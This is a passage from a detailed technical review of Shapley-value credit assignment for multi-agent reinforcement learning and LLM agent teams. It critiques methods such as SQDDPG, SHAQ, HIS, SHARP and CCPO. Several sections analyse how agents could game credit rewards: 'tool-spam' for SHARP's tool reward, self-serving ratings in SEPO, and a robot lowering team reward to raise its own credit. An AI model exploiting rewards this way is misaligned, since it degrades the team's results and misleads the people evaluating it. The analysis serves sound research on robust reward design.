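| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 marines | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 65 | 99 |
| 8 marines | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 100 | 100 | 98 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 85 | 90 | 72 | 15 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 69 | 67 | 80 | 3 | 1 | 90 |
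| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots (enemy has 6 zealots) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The method did best in the two hardest battles, where the zealots have to shield the stalkers. It was 30 points behind QMIX in the battle with the colossus. Li and colleagues explain that the units there mainly need to learn to attack the enemy's colossus first, so cooperation matters less. This explanation is plausible, but they gave it after seeing the result. They attribute SQDDPG's failures to its assumption that agents act one after another. Its loss function could also be a reason, and so could its tuning, because researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as its inventors do.

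These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the Shapley value, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. To isolate it, Li and colleagues compared their method with a version that uses the same critic but assigns leave-one-out credit. The Shapley version did better in both battles with marines, and its results varied less between runs. It had no advantage in the battle with two stalkers and three zealots. They ran this comparison only in the three easiest battles, so it isn't clear how much of the 90% and the 20% is due to Shapley credit.

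### Equal credit for everyone's best action

In 2022, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SHAQ*, moved to Q-learning, where each agent has a Q-value for each of its own actions and normally takes the action with the highest one. They begin with a new definition of an agent's contribution. The Markov Shapley value averages the marginal contributions

Φᵢ(s | C) = max V(s; C and i) − max V(s; C)

where V(s; C) is the long-run reward of coalition C from state s and both maxima are over the policies of C's members. A smaller team therefore counts at the best it could do, as if its members had trained without agent i. This avoids the problem of teammates who rely on an agent only because they have never had to manage without it.

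The algorithm never calculates these maxima, however. Wang and colleagues assume instead that each agent's credit is a rescaled copy of the team's Q-value:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = wᵢ(s, aᵢ) Q(s, a) − bᵢ(s)

The paper sets the weight wᵢ to 1/n for each agent's best action, where n is the number of agents. All agents that act optimally then get equal credit, whatever their roles, which the paper calls "extremely fair".

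Equal shares are usually not Shapley values. Two robots that would earn 6 and 2 alone and 10 together have Shapley values of 7 and 3, but equal credit gives them 5 each. Even a robot that can't contribute anything would get a full share. The term bᵢ is meant to deal with this case, but it is always 0 because the paper requires every bᵢ to be at least 0, every wᵢ to be positive and the sum of bᵢ/wᵢ to be 0.

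Training reduces the square of this error:

r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(next step) − Σ δᵢ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)

The factor δᵢ is 1 if agent i took the action with its highest current Q-value. For any other action, a small network computes a factor of at least 1 from the agent's Q-value and the average Q-values of randomly sampled coalitions. The algorithm uses coalitions nowhere else. If δᵢ were always 1, the method would be VDN.

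This lowers the credit for inferior actions. Suppose the team's value is 10 when both robots take their best actions, and each robot's credit is then 5. If A takes a worse action, the team's value is 8. With δ = 1, A's credit for the worse action is 3, so the credits add up to 8. With δ = 2, A's credit is 1.5.

In one test, eight predators hunt eight prey on a grid. The team gains 10 when two predators capture prey together and loses 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the version, when one tries alone. SHAQ solved all three versions. VDN also did well, COMA failed, and QMIX got noticeably worse with the largest penalty. Wang and colleagues also tested SHAQ on eleven StarCraft battles, with five training runs each. In the six battles in the main paper, all from the hard and very hard groups, SHAQ beat every baseline except in one, where a variant of QMIX won.

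The SHAQ paper also reports individual credits in a battle with three marines. When the marines sometimes acted at random, one that faced away from the enemy, out of range, had a credit of 0.84, while the two that were attacking had 5.29 and 4.10. When all three took their best actions, the credits were 5.59, 5.54 and 5.48. The paper presents the first case as evidence that SHAQ identifies agents that contribute nothing. SHAQ does give little credit for a useless action, but a harder test would be a marine that did its best and still contributed nothing. The theory predicts that this marine would get a full share. VDN's credits for best actions were also nearly equal in this battle.

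### Shapley credit on top of the team reward

More recent work goes back to the team reward and adds Shapley credit to it. HIS, from Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, takes its inspiration from a salary with a performance bonus. Half of the team's value goes to the agents in equal parts, and the Shapley value divides the other half:

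credit of i = v(N)/2n + φᵢ(v)/2

The robots that would earn 6 and 2 alone and 10 together then get 6 and 4.

Ding and colleagues state that in a convex game this division is always in the core, so no coalition could earn more by itself. This is incorrect if, for example, A earns 6 alone, B earns nothing alone and together they earn 8. The game is convex and the Shapley values are 7 and 1, but the mixed credits are 5.5 and 2.5, so A would earn more alone. In their proof, Ding and colleagues mistakenly calculate each coalition member's equal share as the coalition's value divided by twice its size, instead of v(N)/2n. For A alone, this gives 3 instead of 2.

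The trained algorithm uses a different mixture anyway. HIS starts from HASAC, an existing algorithm that trains all agents on the team reward and updates them one after another. Each agent's policy update has three parts:

- It raises the team's Q-value for the agent's new actions.
- It rewards some randomness in the policy, to keep the agent exploring.
- It makes past actions more likely in proportion to their Shapley credit.

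The first part uses the full team value. Taken literally, this makes the weight on the team's value relative to Shapley credit n times as large as in the formula, which matters in a test with ten agents. The Shapley credits come from a central critic with masked actions, as in Shapley Counterfactual Credits. The critic trains only on the team reward. The algorithm also applies a Box–Cox transformation, a standard way to make skewed data more symmetrical, to the log-probabilities of past actions.

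Ding and colleagues tested HIS on 21 tasks, with five training runs per task. Three were simple movement games. In nine, two robot hands had to throw, catch or hand over objects, or open and close doors. In the other nine, several agents each controlled some of the joints of one simulated robot. In all 21, HIS outperformed HASAC and several other recent algorithms, most of which train on a shared reward.

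Their comparison of variants is more useful for judging Shapley credit because it changes one part of the algorithm at a time. In three tasks, performance fell significantly when they replaced the Shapley credit with the team's value. It also fell when they dropped the team's value and used only Shapley credit, so both parts helped in these tasks. The benefit also depended on how they computed the Shapley credit. When they used newly sampled actions instead of past ones, the agents failed to learn effective policies. These experiments don't address whether keeping a team reward also protects against exploitation.

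### Axioms in place of the formula

The other recent approach trains networks to satisfy Shapley's axioms instead of computing his formula. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that the result must be the Shapley value because no other rule satisfies the axioms. Their method, the Shapley Machine, is for open teams, in which the algorithm trains only some of the members and the others may be unfamiliar. It gives each agent i a value network Vᵢ and uses three axioms as design rules.

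For symmetry, all agents share one network, with an identity number as part of the input. For efficiency, a term in the loss penalises any gap between the sum of the agents' values and the team's value. Each agent also trains on an adjusted reward:

reward of i = r − α Σ [Vⱼ(s) − γVⱼ(next state)], summed over the other agents j

If the other agents' values are correct, each bracket is agent j's share of the current reward. With α = 1, agent i would be left with its own share.

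The rule for linearity, a slightly stronger version of additivity, is less direct. The standard proof of Shapley's theorem breaks a game into simple games, one for each non-empty coalition. Wang and colleagues pair each simple game with an estimate of the team's value that adds the actual rewards of the next k steps to a prediction for the rest. They then average these estimates, with weights that shrink as k grows, up to a maximum k equal to the number of non-empty coalitions. This is a standard technique called truncated TD(λ), and only the choice of maximum is new. They justify the pairing by arguing that estimates should vary more both for larger coalitions and for more steps, which is closer to an analogy than a derivation.

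In practice the maximum often makes little difference. In theory it is the number of non-empty coalitions, which is 7 for three agents and 31 for five. In a five-agent battle, however, a maximum of 70 gave nearly the same learning curve as 31, because the later weights are almost zero. For larger teams the researchers used the length of the episode. They describe 120 steps as close to the theoretical number for eight agents, which they give as 127, but eight agents have 255 non-empty coalitions.

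A bigger problem with the claim that the trained values are Shapley values is that dividing the reward equally is also efficient, symmetric and linear. The null player axiom rules out equal division, which would give an idle agent a share. The other three axioms determine the Shapley value only if efficiency includes the null player condition, as it does in Shapley's 1953 paper. According to the paper, its representation of games already includes this condition, but nothing in the loss makes an idle agent's value zero.

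The settings also keep the values far from any division of the reward. In the experiments, α was 0.01, so each agent trained on almost the whole team reward. The efficiency term had a weight of 0.01 or 0.001, against 0.5 for fitting each agent's own value. Again by this report's own calculation, which ignores the paper's rescaling of rewards, the two robots' values in the relay game would settle at about 9.7 each with the larger efficiency weight. Their total would be about 19.4, while efficiency requires 10.

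A second version, the Banzhaf Machine, drops the efficiency requirement and trains every agent on the unadjusted team reward. Like the Banzhaf index, it is meant to be symmetric and linear, but many other rules have these properties too. It is easier to understand as ordinary training on a shared reward with a particular maximum for k. In the battles with eight and ten agents, it is identical to the baseline algorithms.

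Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a predator task and four StarCraft battles, with partners pretrained using other researchers' algorithms. They added the axioms to two existing algorithms, IPPO and POAM, the second of which also predicts what its teammates will do. The Shapley version did best in most tasks, sometimes only narrowly, and the Banzhaf version did best in the rest. With POAM, the Shapley version also did better with partners from unfamiliar training runs in every task except the ten-agent battle. With partners from unfamiliar algorithms, the Banzhaf version was usually as good or better, so the efficiency axiom may make it harder to adapt to new kinds of teammate.

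Larger teams also made the Shapley version unstable. Each agent's adjusted reward depends on the predicted values of all the others, and the researchers suspect that the prediction errors add up. Limiting how fast the values could change helped with POAM but not enough with IPPO.

### What the theory assumes about teams

The SQDDPG and SHAQ papers both rely on a theory of convex games but define convexity too weakly. They require only that any two disjoint coalitions earn at least as much together as apart, a property called superadditivity. The glove game is superadditive but not convex, and its Shapley division is outside the core. The claim in both papers that Shapley credit is always in the core therefore needs a stronger assumption. Ding and colleagues use the standard definition of convexity for HIS.

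The Shapley Machine makes an even stricter assumption, that every simple game in the sum has a positive weight. The paper treats this as a consequence of superadditivity. The glove game is superadditive, but its weight for all three players together is −1, because the two right gloves can replace each other.

Even superadditivity is a strong assumption for a real team. If either of two robots could make a delivery worth 10 by itself, superadditivity would require them to earn at least 20 together, but they earn 10. Traffic Junction, one of SQDDPG's test environments, also breaks the condition. A car alone on the road can't collide with anyone, so two cars that obstruct each other earn less than the sum of what each would earn alone. SHAQ's theory allows no negative rewards, but its predator test has penalties. The algorithms often work well in such cases anyway, but there the theory and the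 results aren't evidence for each other. Shapley Counterfactual Credits doesn't need a particular kind of game, since it makes no claim about the core.

SQDDPG also assumes that every agent observes the full state. The SQDDPG paper acknowledges that convexity can't be guaranteed in applications, and that without it training may end in a local optimum. It argues that when convexity holds, the team does best if each agent maximises its own credit, but this doesn't follow from the credits adding up.

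All six methods use more information during training than the agents have after training. For the Shapley Machine, this includes the observations of partners it doesn't control. It estimates those partners' values by giving the shared network an unused identity number. The other five methods assume that every member of the team is being trained.

### Exploitation in the experiments

The main experiments on SQDDPG, Shapley Counterfactual Credits, SHAQ, HIS and the Shapley Machine measured team rewards, success rates and learning speed. For SQDDPG and SHAQ, the researchers also checked whether the credits looked reasonable. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could raise its credit by lowering the team reward or by taking credit from others.

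Wang and colleagues suggest that SHAQ's credits for inferior actions could help detect attacks on industrial controllers. The Shapley Machine paper warns that better coordination could help agents to "exploit or collude with others", for example in automated markets. Ding and colleagues consider it an advantage of HIS that agents learn to maximise their individual interests as well as the team's.

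Good team results are some evidence against serious exploitation, since a team that wins 99% of its battles can't be losing much to sabotage. But in the battle with the colossus, where Shapley Counterfactual Credits won 60% of the time and QMIX won 90%, we can't tell from the win rates whether the units were competing for credit, the critic was inaccurate, or the explanation that Li and colleagues give is right.

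Several of the tests would also make exploitation hard to find. In SHAQ and the Shapley Machine, all agents share one network, and in Shapley Counterfactual Credits, all units of the same type do. If one marine learns to take credit from another, the other marine's policy changes too and may learn the same behavior. Separate policies, as in HIS, give an agent more opportunity to gain at another's expense.

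A direct test would take fairly little extra computation, because these algorithms already compute every agent's credit during training. One could freeze the policies of all agents but one, keep training that agent on its credit, and record whether the credit rises while the team reward falls. One would also have to actually run some of the partial coalitions, because otherwise a rise in credit could just be an error in the network's predictions.

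## Shapley-style credit for teams of language models

A team of language models, such as a planner and its workers, usually earns a single reward for a correct final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) finds the lazy agent problem in these teams too.

Most of the algorithms for games and robots need a critic, which is hard to train when an action is a whole text that may never occur again. Language-model training often doesn't use one. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the team answers the same question several times, and training makes what the agents wrote in the better-scoring runs more likely. Credit assignment then only has to change the reward used for each agent in this comparison. Since the teams are small, researchers can get some coalition values by masking or rerunning parts of real episodes.

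### SHARP's three rewards

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, appeared in February 2026, with a revision in June. One language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. The planner writes a subtask, a worker carries it out with search tools and reports back, and the planner eventually writes the answer. Each agent's reward has three parts:

1. The broadcast reward is 1 for every agent if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
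2. The marginal credit of a worker is the team's score minus its score with that worker masked, so it can be 1, 0 or −1.
3. The tool reward is the average validity of the agent's tool calls, or 0 if it made none.

The weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The planner has no masked run of its own. Its marginal credit is a constant λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0. SHARP runs eight episodes per question, normalises each agent's total reward across those episodes and updates the shared model.

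Suppose a planner calls four workers and every tool call is valid, but the answer is correct only because of the first worker. The first worker gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9, and each of the others gets 1.0. With λ = 1, the planner's marginal credit is 1/4 and its total is about 1.2. Its total would have been 1.9 if it had called only the first worker, so the average discourages unnecessary calls.

The tool reward has a small loophole. An agent that makes one valid but pointless call gains up to 0.1 over an agent that makes none. The paper's main text defines the reward as an average, under which further calls add nothing. The pseudocode in the appendix uses a sum instead, so every further valid call would increase the reward. Zhang lists such "tool-spam" among the recurring ways agents exploit these rewards.

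The paper prints two cases in full. In one, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker found the correct figure, 92%. When the worker's reply was masked, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1. The planner wrote a new answer after the masking, so in practice the method looks more like a partial replay than its definition suggests.

### Leave-one-out credit under a Shapley label

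*Who Deserves the Reward?* gives Shapley's formula, but its method, SHARP, calculates only one of the terms, the worker's leave-one-out credit. In a team of n agents, this term has a weight of 1/n. The rest of the weight is on comparisons with smaller coalitions, which SHARP never evaluates. Repeating the run with the worker masked would make the credit less noisy but wouldn't bring it closer to the Shapley value.

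Suppose the planner sends the same search to two interchangeable workers, and either reply is enough for a correct answer. Leave-one-out credit gives each worker 0, as with the two robots that could each make the delivery alone, while their Shapley values are 1/2 each if the planner is always present. The table compares this case with three others, all calculated for this reference with a correct final answer and λ = 1.

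| Workers needed for the correct answer | SHARP's credit for the two workers | Their Shapley values | SHARP's credit for the planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 |
| Either one | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

SHARP assigns the same credits whether both workers found the answer or the planner already knew it. If workers never hurt the result, the two rules agree for every worker only when at most one worker affects it.

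The planner's credit is even further from a Shapley value. If we count the planner as a player and it needs only one of the two workers, this is the glove game, with the planner holding the only left glove. Its Shapley value is 2/3, but SHARP gives it a marginal credit of 0. A planner that could have answered alone would have a Shapley value of 1, and SHARP would still give it 0. The broadcast reward partly offsets this, since every agent still gets 0.9 for a correct answer.

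The label also appears in the secondary literature. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes SHARP as "sampled coalition-based attribution". SHARP can evaluate only a fraction of the workers to save time, but this setting samples agents rather than coalitions, and each sampled agent still gets leave-one-out credit.

Jiang and colleagues compared leave-one-out credit with exact Shapley values. Three agents worked on separate parts of 50 medical questions, and the researchers scored every subset of their answers to compute the exact values. The two methods' rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.575, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation fell to 0.443 with four agents. It was 0 when each of the three agents had an identical clone, because removing any one agent no longer changed the score.

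Leave-one-out credit may still be a good training signal, but it doesn't satisfy efficiency, so the Shapley axioms can't justify it. SHARP's results are evidence for leave-one-out credit combined with a shared reward, but they are little evidence about the Shapley value.

### Harmful workers and the planner

Because SHARP's reward is 0 or 1, a worker can have positive credit only when the answer is right and negative credit only when it is wrong. Counting negative credits as 0 therefore affects the planner only in failed episodes, where it sets the planner's marginal credit to 0 however many of its workers did harm.

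Suppose one of four workers ruins the answer. A plain average of the workers' credits would give the planner −1/4, but SHARP gives it 0, the same as if the question had been too hard for the whole team. The failure still counts against the planner through the broadcast reward, but the planner gets no specific signal that it ordered a harmful subtask. A graded reward would make this worse, because two workers with credits of 0.5 and −0.5 would give the planner 0.25 even though their credits cancel out.

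"Harmful" here means harmful to the score. In the paper's second case, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker named Thomas Jefferson and pointed out that no formal parties existed yet, and the team answered accordingly. The benchmark expected "Democratic-Republican", which the planner wrote when the worker's reply was missing. The worker therefore received a credit of −1, even though its answer was more historically accurate than the answer key. The paper calls the worker's reasoning "historically nuanced" but still treats the case as one that training should penalise. That is reasonable if the aim is a high benchmark score, but a planner rewarded for truth would do better to keep this worker.

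### SHARP's results

The main experiments used the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained it on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, which require connecting several facts, and tested it on 200 others. They also tested it on three benchmarks not used in training: GAIA-text (tasks for a general assistant), WebWalkerQA (finding information by navigating websites) and FRAMES (factual questions that require retrieval). The table shows scores in percent.

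| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| Single agent, trained with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

MATPO is the most useful comparison because it also trains a planner and workers, but only on the broadcast reward. SHARP's average is 1.75 points higher than MATPO's, with most of the gain on MuSiQue and almost none on FRAMES. The paper's headline figures, 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones, are relative improvements over the average of each group, and both groups include untrained systems. The relative improvement over MATPO alone is 5.7%.

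With 200 test questions, the standard error of a difference between two systems is about 5 points, or somewhat less when both answer the same questions. The 3.76-point lead on MuSiQue could therefore be partly luck, though SHARP came first on all four benchmarks, which is some evidence that the lead is real. SHARP also led MATPO at the smallest model size tested, 0.6 billion parameters, but only by 6.29 to 5.47.

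In the ablations on MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00 without marginal credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only and 50.76 with both. The paper concludes that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other. The pattern on GAIA-text was similar but weaker, with separate gains of 0.65 and 0.88 points and a gain of 2.05 for both together. I wouldn't put much weight on the separate gains, because 0.6 points is about one MuSiQue question. None of the variants replaced leave-one-out credit with an actual Shapley average, which would have been the natural comparison given the method's name.

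Evaluating all the workers roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

The share of harmful subagents fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share of useful ones rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. SHARP trains on the same credit that both measures use, so some improvement is expected. About 83% of subagents still had zero credit. The paper interprets this as a sign that much of the work is redundant or neutral, and recommends more aggressive pruning. But two workers who both find the answer also get zero credit, and pruning both would lose the answer.

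### From the team's score to single messages

Yang and colleagues use the full Shapley average and then divide each agent's credit among its messages. Their November 2025 framework is purely theoretical, and they leave experiments for future work. In their running example, a planner proposes the steps of a data analysis, a database agent runs queries, and an analyst interprets the results. An evaluator scores the outcome between 0 and 1, and any score above 0 counts as a success.

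In a successful episode, replays with missing agents supply the coalition values, and Shapley's formula gives each agent a credit φ, which can be negative. A judge, such as another language model, then labels each message: 1 if it pushed the agent further in the direction of its overall contribution, −1 if it pushed the other way, and 0 if it did neither. A message with label s gets the reward

φ [ 1/k + λ(s − s̄) ]

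where k is the number of messages the agent sent, s̄ is their average label, and λ, which is at most 1/2, controls how much the labels matter.

If an agent has a credit of 0.6 and three messages labelled 1, 0 and −1, then with λ = 1/2 the messages get 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.6. If the agent's credit were −0.6, the messages would get −0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The message labelled −1 would earn the 0.1 because it worked against the agent's harmful contribution.

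An agent's messages receive φ in total, however the judge labels them, so the judge's mistakes only move credit between that agent's own messages. Padding a conversation doesn't raise the total unless it also changes φ. But a neutral message still gets a share, 0.2 in the example. Yang and colleagues say in their discussion that redundant steps get almost no reward, but their formula guarantees this only if the agent sends many messages or has little credit to divide.

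They also state that the credits add up to the team's score. This is true only if a team made up entirely of stand-ins scores 0, which may not be the case when the stand-in is a frozen older model, an option they allow.

Failed episodes get a different treatment, because the credits would have to add up to zero and, in their view, would blur responsibility. The procedure looks for the first harmful message instead:

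1. A judge checks whether the conversation up to some point is still on track. A binary search narrows down the point where it went wrong, which takes about six checks for 64 messages.
2. A second judge labels the later messages according to whether they tried to repair the damage.
3. Training uses pairs of messages with the same history, the harmful one and a better alternative, and makes the better one more likely.

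The argument for abandoning Shapley credit here isn't fully convincing. Suppose A alone would score 1, B alone would score 0 and the two together would score 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. They add up to zero, but B's negative value still shows that B is the problem. SHARP's leave-one-out credit for B would be −1.

The binary search can also miss the first error if a later message corrects it. If message 3 of 16 is wrong, message 6 corrects it and message 12 introduces a new error, a check at message 8 shows the conversation on track. The search then continues in the second half and identifies message 12, which may well be the more useful error to correct.

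Yang and colleagues claim that sabotage can't raise an agent's share, but they don't test this experimentally either. They suggest using Shapley credit late in training, with small models that learn to predict the credits, which would avoid most of the replays.

### A Thinker and a Solver

With only two agents, leave-one-out credit can come very close to the Shapley value. In CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a Thinker writes reasoning about a mathematics problem and a Solver then gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward for the Solver's answer without the Thinker's text.

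Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so it gets a mixture instead:

credit of Solver = g × (joint reward) + (1 − g) × (solo reward)

Both rewards are rescaled first. The factor g is 1/2 if the Thinker has made no difference on average, above 1/2 if it has helped, and below 1/2 if it has done harm.

If the Thinker alone is worth 0, its Shapley value is half the difference between the joint and solo rewards, and the Solver's is half their sum. The Thinker's leave-one-out credit is therefore twice its Shapley value, and rescaling removes the factor of 2. The Solver's mixture also matches its Shapley value when g = 1/2, apart from the rescaling. CCPO thus comes closer to the Shapley value than SHARP does, even though the CCPO paper itself warns that leave-one-out credit is "not a full Shapley estimator" and can be biased when contributions interact strongly.

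The paper also proves that subtracting the solo reward doesn't change the average direction of the Thinker's training compared with a shared reward, because the solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction only changes how noisy the training signal is. Any advantage over shared reward must therefore come from less noise, from the rescaling (which the proof doesn't cover) or from the Solver's different reward.

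The experiments trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared CCPO with shared reward on up to five benchmarks. With GRPO, CCPO improved accuracy for all four models on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Across all benchmarks, it was better in 13 of 18 comparisons. With another training algorithm, GSPO, it was better in 7 of 15, worse in 5 and equal in 3. On AMC23, CCPO scored 35% against 25% for shared reward with one model, and 45% against 57.5% with another. Each AMC23 problem counts for 2.5 points, so these are differences of only four and five problems. All the results come from single training runs, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo answers.

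The researchers also removed the Thinker after training. MATH500 accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for the smallest of three models and by less than 2 points for the other two. The Solvers had evidently learned to use the Thinker's text, but they kept most of their accuracy without it.

The same paper proposes a second method, SEPO, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings determine each agent's share of the credit, which changes a reward of 1 or −1 by at most 0.2. An agent could raise its reward by rating itself highly and its partner poorly when it expects the answer to be correct, and doing the opposite when it expects a mistake. This would take credit from the partner without adding value. An agent wouldn't gain by ruining the answer, though, because a correct answer always earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8. The paper warns that such ratings may be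 exploitable, but its experiments measured only accuracy, where SEPO's results were as mixed as CCPO's.

### Shapley values from a single transcript

Jiang and colleagues introduced a tracing method called semantic cooperative games in July 2026. The method starts with the items on a scoring checklist that the final answer satisfied. For each item, a language model traces the supporting statements back through the conversation and notes which agents supplied them. This produces a logical condition, from which the Shapley values are calculated.

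In one of their examples, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agents A and B reached it together, one by extracting the symptoms and the other by interpreting them, and C reached it independently. The diagnosis therefore requires "(A and B) or C". C's Shapley value is 6.67 points, and A and B get 1.67 each. Leave-one-out credit would be 0 for all three, because the team would still reach the diagnosis if any one agent were removed.

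On the 50 medical questions, the total error in the agents' credits averaged 6.61 points with this method, 15.08 with leave-one-out credit, and 12.90 when a language model judged each agent's contribution as a whole. The test suited the method because the agents worked independently and the researchers excluded checklist items on which repeated scoring disagreed. About 22% of items in a sample of 15 cases had such a disagreement for at least one subset of agents.

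Some of the remaining errors involved the same redundancy that makes leave-one-out credit fail. In one case, two agents recognised a skin infection, cutaneous leishmaniasis. The tracing model credited only the agent that called it a strong suspicion, because the checklist required a possible diagnosis and the other agent had stated it as a fact. That agent lost its share of the credit for the item.

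In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into one agent's output at a time, in four kinds of workflow with 50 cases each. They compared the resulting drops in score with the agents' credits from undisturbed runs. The rank correlation averaged 0.868 for medium and strong errors, 0.612 for weak ones and 0.810 when they removed the agent altogether. Some agents didn't fit this pattern, and they are the most relevant cases for exploitation. They contributed little content and had little credit, but could still ruin the whole result when their output was false. Jiang and colleagues didn't train any agents on the credits.

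## Whether maximising one's own credit serves the team

The usual argument for training agents on Shapley credit has two premises: the credits add up to the team reward, and each agent learns to raise its own credit. It seems to follow that the team reward must rise. Wang and colleagues reason this way in the SQDDPG paper, concluding that "each agent only needs to maximize its own Shapley value" for the team to reach its highest reward.

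An agent that raises its own credit may lower a teammate's credit by more, in which case the team's total falls. The argument that maximising one's own credit serves the team therefore needs a further premise, that no agent's gain comes with a larger loss for the others. This premise does not follow from Shapley's axioms.

### A robot that works alone

In the relay game, each robot carries the parcel halfway and gets a credit of 5. Suppose A can also carry the parcel the whole way itself, with payoffs made up for this reference. This is slower than the relay, so the delivery earns only 6, or 8 if B is there to hold the doors open. B still can't earn anything by itself.

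| A's choice | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB), the team reward | A's credit | B's credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Working alone | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A's credit for working alone is ½(6 + 8 − 0) = 7. If A switches from the relay to working alone, it gains 2, B loses 4 and the team loses 2. This is exploitation in the sense used here, but A doesn't have to plan it. A only has to try both options and repeat the one with the higher credit.

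The credits themselves are sound. All the coalition values are exact, and both games are convex, so both divisions are in the core. When A works alone, for example, A gets 7 and could earn only 6 without B, while B gets 1 and could earn nothing without A. Learning in small steps doesn't help. If A works alone with probability p, its credit is 5 + 2p and the team reward is 10 − 2p, so every step that raises A's credit lowers the team reward.

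### Rewards from teams that never operate

Half of A's credit depends on what A would earn without B, even though B is always there. If A switches to working alone, the team's actual reward falls by 2, but the reward A would earn without B rises by 6. The Shapley value weights the two changes equally, so A's credit rises by (6 − 2)/2 = 2.

The same thing can happen in larger teams. Suppose only agent i changes its policy, so that coalitions without i keep their values. Working through Shapley's formula, one can find the change in i's credit in two steps:

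1. For each team size from 1 to n, take the average change in value over the coalitions of that size that include i.
2. Take the plain average of these n numbers.

The Shapley value gives equal weight to an agent's average marginal contribution at each coalition size, but only the full team ever operates. In a team of ten, 90% of the weight is therefore on coalitions that never operate. An agent that lowers the team reward by 8 but raises the value of every smaller coalition it belongs to by 1 gains 0.1 in credit (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8).

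An agent that maximises its Shapley credit acts as if its teammates were often absent. A, for example, acts as if B were absent half the time. If B really were absent that often, A would be right to work alone, which would give an average reward of 7, compared with 5 for the relay. The two options give the same average reward when B is absent a quarter of the time. Shapley credit could therefore be a sensible training signal for agents that will work in changing teams, but in a team that is always complete, it favours all-rounders over specialists for no good reason.

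If both robots can work alone, each can even end up with less credit. In this variant, a robot that works alone earns 4.

| A's choice | B's choice | v(A) | v(B) | Team reward | A's credit | B's credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relay | Relay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Alone | Relay | 4 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Relay | Alone | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Alone | Alone | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

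All four games are convex. Robots A and B each get more credit by working alone, whatever the other does. So both work alone and get a credit of 4 each, when the relay would have given them 5 each. The robots started with a shared reward and no conflict of interest, but the credit rule put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

The two robots are jointly maximising the quantity ½[v(A) + v(B) + v(AB)], which game theorists call the potential. Whenever either robot changes its policy, its credit changes by exactly as much as the potential. The potential is 5 when both relay, 6 when one works alone and 8 when both work alone. Learning therefore doesn't cycle here, but it leads the robots to maximise the potential rather than the team's reward.

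### Credit that rises and falls with the team reward

Leave-one-out credit doesn't have this problem. A gets 10 − 0 = 10 for the relay and 8 − 0 = 8 for working alone, so it prefers the relay. The number subtracted is what the team would earn without A, which doesn't depend on what A does. Any change in A's behaviour therefore changes its credit and the team reward by the same amount. The drawback, again, is that the credits don't add up to the team reward. When A works alone, for example, they total 10 but the team earns 8.

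Researchers were studying this property in the late 1990s, long before anyone used Shapley credit with deep learning. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* calls a system "factored" if an agent that raises its own utility can't thereby lower the utility of the whole system. It defines a "wonderful life utility", which subtracts what the system would achieve with the agent's part fixed at some constant value. If the constant stands for absence, this is leave-one-out credit. (The name alludes to the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.)

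*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general rule. A difference utility has the form

U = G(everyone's actions) − D(everyone else's actions)

where G is the team reward and D can be any function. Every difference utility is factored, because the agent has no influence on D. The team reward itself is the case D = 0, so it is aligned too. A good choice of D removes much of the noise from the other agents and leaves the incentive unchanged.

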